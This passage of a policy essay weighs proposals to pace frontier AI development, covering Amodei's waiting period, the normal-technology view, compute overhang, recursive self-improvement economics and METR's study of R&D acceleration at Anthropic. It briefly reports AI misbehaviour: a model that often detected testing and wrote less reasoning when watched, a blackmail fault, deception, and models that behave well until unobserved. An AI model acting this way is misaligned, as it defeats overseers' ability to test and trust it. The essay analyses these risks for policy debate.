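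In September Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying them. The evaluators are meant to make the other promises believable. Anthropic's reports on its own models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

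In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. He argues that self-regulation is not enough when one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles, which would apply only to the developers of the most advanced models:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents.
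2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every leading company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to develop the next generation.
5. Regulators block models above certain capability thresholds if safety has not improved to match.

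The fourth principle is the speed limit, a waiting period that gives people time to study each new model before it works on its successor. A qualified agency could extend the period. Without it, a company could put a new model to work on its successor as soon as training finished, and the model could pass on a fault before anyone had looked for one. Amodei accepts AI as a research assistant but calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself.

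The table uses invented numbers to show when the limit would matter. It gives the number of generations per year if each model has to wait, then spends a fixed time helping to develop its successor, which has to wait in turn.

| Time to develop a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

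If development takes three months, a 90-day wait halves the number of generations per year. If automated research shortened development to two weeks, the same wait would reduce the number from 26 per year to three or four, while a 14-day wait would still allow 13. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when AI has made it very fast.

However, the rule limits only how often a model can help build a better one, and each new model could still be much more capable than the last. That is one reason to have capability thresholds as well. A company could also start on the next model during the wait, using people and older models, or make many improvements to an existing model that are each too small to trigger the rule.

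Sixty to ninety days is also a short time to correct a fault. OpenAI was still using an instruction to keep goblins out of its models' answers more than five months after it first noticed them appearing there. Evaluators might find a serious fault during the wait, and perhaps its cause, but the company would probably need longer to retrain the model and confirm the fix. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length.

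Amodei exempts safety work from the wait. This makes sense if the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safety research and public understanding, a possibility that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises. But a model could then do safety research before anyone had finished checking whether the model was safe.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Amodei thinks stopping AI development completely is infeasible and undesirable. Many organisations can build powerful AI, and he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. He also expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Above all, he believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

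The hope of benefits from AI is a weaker reason not to slow down than it seems. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building stronger models while people kept using the current ones, which could still transform science and medicine. Some treatments might come only from better models, though, and a long halt would delay those.

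MIRI rejects Amodei's more important belief, that safe development is possible, arguing that extra time would not remove the critical try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small, and calls even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate".

These criticisms weaken Christiano's case less, because better security and governance would make a halt easier too. Amodei's fifth principle would also stop a company from going further if its safety work fell behind. MIRI wants the halt to begin now, while Amodei would wait until a model crossed a threshold that nobody has yet set. Some politicians are closer to MIRI's position. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development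 until federal safety rules exist, as Common Dreams reported.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

Rodriguez thinks that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to hold back first, even if all would prefer a slower race. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's September call and promised to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

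Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's reason assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it, which is the point in dispute. His administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei notes that a White House accord supports steps like his plan for evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits the pace of development.

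Competition with China is a problem for Amodei's timetable. When Anthropic delayed training its next model, he called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yet he wants an extra year or two, and if only American companies slowed down by that much, they could lose their entire lead.

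He would try to preserve it with export controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true for a delay of a few months, but a delay of a year or two would probably need Chinese cooperation, or controls that slowed China by about as much.

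A law would mean that no American company had to slow down before its domestic competitors, but it would also give regulators a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour. Exempting smaller companies, as Amodei proposes, would reduce their costs but would not stop a regulator from making a bad decision or serving the companies it oversees.

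### What the time is for, and when it would be enough

According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei would spend the extra time on running AI development more carefully and on alignment, testing and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. It is less clear when enough of this work would be done. He leaves the capability thresholds to a qualified agency such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and proposes no values for them. Pachocki's minimum standards would also need to be made specific before an auditor could check them. Anthropic's delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its own progress, so the judgement rests with the company that wants to train the model.

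Good test results might not show that a model is safe, either. Testers found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Christiano's goal of being able to stop later is easier to check. A government could hire experts to try to steal a model, or order a company to halt a training run and see how long it took. These tests might still be very hard to pass. Mowshowitz thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on the large commercial cloud services, though a company might have some chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself.

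For alignment itself, a more convincing sign would be fixes from one model still working on the next, more capable one, for several generations in a row. A slower pace would give developers time to find out whether this happens. But even a long run of successes would not answer MIRI's objection about the critical try.

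## The view that progress will be gradual enough to learn from mistakes

Some researchers think AI will change the world slowly enough for people to fix most problems through ordinary trial and error, as they did with electricity and cars. If they are right, limiting the speed of AI development would delay useful products and prevent little harm. Christiano and Amodei want to slow development because they expect it to move too fast for people to correct mistakes.

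Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to arrive. The term doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They reject fast takeoff, but present their forecast as the median outcome, not a certainty. In September 2025, they said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were expanding the essay into a book for 2027.

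### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often group together as AI progress. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Application, which they call innovation, is making products that use those methods. Adoption is deciding to use those products, and widespread adoption may require new working practices and laws. A company can make a better model in months, but application and adoption have their own speed limits.

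The main precedent cited for this view is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who simply replaced steam with electric power gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

The evidence on AI itself is harder to interpret. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are too old to settle much now. Software engineering is a better test, because programmers adopted AI agents unusually quickly. In a July 2026 keynote, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's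 work to begin with. People still have to decide what to build and understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learnt partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition. Narayanan's team also found that, over about two years of new models, the accuracy of AI agents on its tests rose sharply, while their reliability, which includes doing the same task equally well each time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Buyers therefore have good reason to be slow to adopt such agents.

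Self-driving cars show how this caution slows trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That took more than two decades, because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. Two decades is long enough for sixty of the four-month correction cycles in the earlier example.

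Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same process to catch misaligned systems. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. MIRI would answer that a capable enough system would behave well until it no longer had to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models already deceive people to some extent, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and defences outside the model can stop an attack that its training did not prevent.

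*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that such control would be enough without alignment. Much depends on how capable the systems become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are wrong, their defences would have to work against much more capable systems than the ones they have in mind.

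### Resilience when forecasts conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, and they do not ask governments to rely on their forecast. They expect experts to go on disagreeing. They also don't think policymakers can settle the matter by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base an estimate on. Christiano admits that his own numbers lack such a basis, but he acts on them anyway.

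"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But astronomers could study the asteroid without bringing it closer. Researchers learn most about powerful AI by building it, so if the danger is real, the research needed to settle the question also adds to it.

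They favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for hospitals and power grids. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open models, whose files anyone can download. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that rivals can match the most advanced models within months, so restrictions give little extra time. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and engineers responded with better software testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

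Resilience could also give developers more chances to correct mistakes. In the earlier example, the gap ended at the first model whose failures nobody could repair, and that model arrives later if banks, power grids and biological laboratories are harder to attack. But most of the work has yet to be done. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame a policymaking process that struggles to coordinate many agencies and organisations.

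One part of their programme does depend on a forecast. They favour open models and competition among developers because these keep power from concentrating and give more people the tools to defend themselves. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

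Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will "mediate all of our information diet", as the Washington State broadcaster TVW reported in November 2026. He has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, there would be more time for trial and error. His fear of centralised control is a good reason to be careful about who enforces a speed limit, but it doesn't affect how likely a takeover is.

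### Finding faults while they are small

AI companies have also made a case for gradual progress. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman set out OpenAI's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. OpenAI would release a series of increasingly capable models instead of working in secret and releasing a very powerful one at the end. Under this policy, known as iterative deployment, users find faults that testers missed while the models are still too weak for those faults to do much damage. Lawmakers, who usually respond to things that already exist, can also respond to the released models.

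Early chatbot failures support this. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved wildly in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected users to send it more than a few messages. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures, and had to deal with the results in public. Both failures were embarrassing, but they did little damage and were easy to see.

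Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied this to alignment in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022). In a sudden takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so the few people who already worry about it have to do most of the work. In a gradual takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in commercial systems that cannot cause a catastrophe. Companies then work on these problems as a normal part of business, because the faults make their products worse. He concluded that people worried about catastrophe should look for the problems that industry would not solve by default.

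Events since then partly support him. The goblins and the blackmail both appeared in models too weak to do lasting harm. User complaints helped expose the goblins, but Anthropic found the blackmail, the more serious fault, only by looking for it. Wentworth thinks a gradual takeoff barely helps, since companies mostly repair the faults they can see. Shlegeris's advice allows for a milder form of this problem.

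Whether companies make the effort seems to depend on how easily people can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came to lead the self-driving industry. Its rival Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. People can easily trace a crash to the company whose car was involved. Social media companies faced much less pressure, because researchers still disagree about how much harm their recommendation algorithms cause. Some alignment failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are easy to trace, as a crash is. When a model behaves well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere, the harm is harder to trace, as it is with social media, and the market may not punish the model's maker until much later.

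### Spare computing power

Altman also wrote that short timelines to AGI with a slow takeoff looked safest, partly because an early start would leave less spare computing power. Manufacturers make more and better chips every year, so if developers hold back, whoever starts again can immediately train a far larger model.

Suppose the computing power available for training quadruples every year. Developers who always use all of it train models with 1, 4 and 16 units in successive years. If they stop for two years after the first model while chip production continues, they can go straight from 1 unit to 16. They reach the same size on the same date, but without the chance to learn from the failures of a 4-unit model.

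Supporters of this argument add that coordination is easier while only a few companies can build the most advanced models. They also think a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on. It could therefore make sense to reach AGI some years earlier in return for a slower takeoff afterwards.

The argument works only if chips keep accumulating during the delay. Yudkowsky's proposal would stop hardware progress too, and a long halt might reduce demand for chips anyway. Anyone who accepts the argument should also want chip production to grow slowly, but AI companies have not been asking for that. A company also can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If the acceleration comes from AI doing AI research, starting early might use up the spare chips but also make the acceleration come sooner.

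The length of the delay matters too. If computing power quadruples every year, it grows by about 41% during a 90-day delay and sixteenfold during a two-year delay. So spare computing power is a serious objection to a long halt that does not restrict chip production, but a minor one to a waiting period like Amodei's.

OpenAI has since become more willing to slow down. By August 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* OpenAI's official account backed the letter, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, the company wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless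 and until it can be done safely".

This is less of a reversal than it looks, because in 2023 Altman and two colleagues had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. OpenAI's plan was always to move quickly at first and slow down later, so it depended on companies being able to slow down. Christiano doubts that the companies' security is good enough to allow this.

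### When the acceleration happens inside AI companies

Slow adoption protects people only from AI that has to wait for somebody to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, so they consider the speed of invention largely irrelevant to its effects. But an AI company is the first user of its own models, and it needs nobody else's trust to put them to work on research. METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

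The Hugging Face break-in exposed the same gap, since other businesses' slow adoption of OpenAI's agents did nothing to prevent it. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They had human attackers in mind, but a misaligned system with internet access would not have to wait either.

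In a September 2026 note, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research it had handed over to AI, Narayanan denied that delegating tasks is the same as automating research, or that either must lead to an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, and he expects that work to limit the pace. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

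These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion is imminent, but a developer can run out of attempts even without an explosion. In the earlier example, doubling the pace of progress halved the number of correction cycles.

In his keynote, Narayanan also argued that recursive self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the lab. Even if AI designed a cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to test it in clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. He expects self-improvement to work best where a computer can check the result, such as making models faster, and to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. This argument is weaker for attacks than for cures, because someone breaking into a computer needs no clinical trial and learns at once whether the attempt worked.

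Narayanan concedes the most important part of the objection in his September note. He considers the human bottleneck essential to keeping control, though he thinks people need not approve every task as long as they have enough points at which to oversee the process. He accepts that full recursive self-improvement could remove those points, and he thinks regulators should focus on that closed loop rather than on thresholds for computing power or harm. He had already said in the keynote that his framework applies unless a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

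That brings him close to Amodei on the most dangerous case, although Amodei also wants capability thresholds. But people slow research down, so competing companies will be tempted to remove them. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that a person who must approve every decision tends either to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe alternative. Lighter oversight would come under similar pressure as AI took over more of the research, and there might be no obvious day on which the research began to run without people.

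A regulator would therefore need something definite to check, such as whether a named person can explain each major change to a training run and has the authority to stop it. Amodei's waiting period would be easier to enforce, because an inspector needs to know only when a model finished training and when work on its successor began.

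## How fast progress could go once AI does AI research

Narayanan and Amodei both see research that runs without people as the most dangerous case. If such research were merely fast, developers would still have some chance to correct their mistakes, but they could lose it if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Economists have a simple model of this feedback loop, and in 2026 several groups tried to estimate its parameters.

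### The feedback loop as a formula

Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, S doubles. Let R stand for research effort, the total useful work that people and AI systems put into improving the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

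dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles that speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles, because the extra researchers partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time S doubles.

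Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets those chips do proportionally more research, so R grows in step with S. In suitable units, the formula becomes

dS/dt = S^(λ+1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement still helps with the next, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty, so progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues estimate this r at 1.2 to 1.9 from past data.

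After a few doublings, small differences in r lead to large differences in doubling time. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of S takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| | λ = 1.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 6.5 years |
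| Time for all ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

All three columns end with software 1,024 times as good as at the start. With λ at 1.3, the seventh doubling takes about three and a half months, less than the four-month correction cycle in the earlier example. From then on, the software more than doubles in the time a developer takes to correct one fault.

The formula cannot hold forever, because with λ at 1.3 it would fit infinitely many doublings into the first five and a half years. At some point r would have to fall. A λ of 1.3 is also generous, because doubling the research effort would then make progress about two and a half times as fast. Smaller exponents, such as a λ of 0.65 and a β of 0.5, could give the same r, but each doubling would then take 90% as long as the last, so progress would accelerate more gradually.

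Cunningham and colleagues point out that research could be fully automatic and still slow down if r were below 1, so an explosion need not follow, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

### Why the loop might stall

The most common objection to the idea that progress would be fast concerns computing power. Researchers find out whether an idea works mainly by training models with it, and extra researchers cannot do that without chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10% for the final training runs of its models. If experiments are what limits progress, a company that could suddenly run a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

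Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, and better software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. But using less compute per experiment helps only if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, and the newest models keep growing, the number of useful experiments may not rise at all.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. The 2026 paper, which they both helped write, calls their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also left open whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. The objection is serious, but nobody has yet shown that it is decisive.

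Some evidence suggests that software progress depends on a growing supply of chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pre-training methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, new methods would help only developers with enough computing power to use them, and progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips ran short, they might look for other methods and find them.

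The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop is slower because it requires building factories and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, argues that progress faces a different obstacle because good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. There is strong evidence for this in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more researchers. This is a sound reason to reject Good's confidence, since tireless researchers are no use if each discovery takes far more work than the last.

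Evidence from other industries does not show that progress in AI must slow down. The formula already allows for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and progress still accelerates if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Unlike a better variety of wheat, which does not breed the next variety, a better AI may be able to do the research that improves AI further. Past experience in other industries is therefore good evidence that β is well above zero, but weak evidence about r in a field where the research workforce could grow as the product improves.

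AI may also run out of the kind of improvements it is good at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only some of them. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026 and made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the program was already highly optimised, and the agents have improved since.

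Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 10 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55. If AI makes it 100 times as efficient, the total falls only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up sharply while the improvable process still uses much of the computing power, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. AI probably helps most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in making a model cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of model.

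A short spurt of progress could still be dangerous, because a developer that needs four months to correct a fault gains little from knowing that progress will slow in a year.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

People still do most AI research, with AI's help, so the question for the next few years is how strongly AI progress already feeds back on itself. Cunningham and colleagues divide this feedback loop into three links. Better software makes AI models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort improves the software. They estimate the strength of each link and multiply the three estimates. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips.

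They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which suggests an r of about 1. From these figures, they calculate that progress would be self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

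The economists have almost no direct evidence of how much AI raised productivity, so they make a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. AI gave little measurable help with engineering at the start of that period. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. At face value, that is a 9% gain in productivity per point, which is below the threshold, and the economists think the survey figure is very likely too high.

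They also think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over the past year and a half may therefore understate the loop's current strength.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would work out at only 2% to 4% per point. But one recent estimate is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% is above it. Generous assumptions therefore put the loop just over the threshold, and cautious ones put it at about a seventh of the strength required. In a METR note (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, the paper's lead author, describe the calibration as very loose and say they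 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the economists' figures, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Most of this gap disappears if the fourfold productivity gain in their figures is replaced with the lower numbers from METR's survey, because the loop would then have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI helps researchers.

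Nobody has measured well how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies that AI coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher can do. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

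Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold figure to mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The author considers that very unlikely. Even if employees did work faster, the company's progress might not speed up by as much, since they may still have to wait for experiments.

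### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast the models were improving. Its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is the most detailed outside study so far of how AI is changing research inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

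Anthropic gave METR far more information than it publishes. According to METR's report, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length, this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

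METR's main estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR also considered its interviews and data it could not publish, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

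Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model. The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training ended between July and October. Their inclusion also makes it less convincing that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and then went on as before, which the released models alone could have suggested. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the April jump into a rise from about 12 to 87 hours in the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

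Anthropic's Opus 5.5 documentation gave a figure of at least 1.5 only about six weeks before METR's report. These increases could mean that progress is still accelerating, or that a few new scores can move the estimate a lot. With data on so few models, both are probably true to some extent.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI still mainly assists people, but METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

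The surveys and interviews are consistent with a doubling of the pace but add little to the case for it. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason for caution about every estimate that relies on researchers' self-reports.

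Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 times the old pace, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9 times. This range deserves at least as much attention as the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether the higher or lower figure is more reliable. The industry-wide figure could also be lower because Anthropic is ahead of its rivals in using AI for research.

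METR acknowledges that it could be overstating the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR could instead be understating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. This finding matters most for the future, but METR is least sure of it. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. It sees a significant risk of further acceleration but accepts that it may have missed an important obstacle.

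Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still say that its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

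In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing the causes of an acceleration could spread it. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in what it removed, and was preparing to go public.

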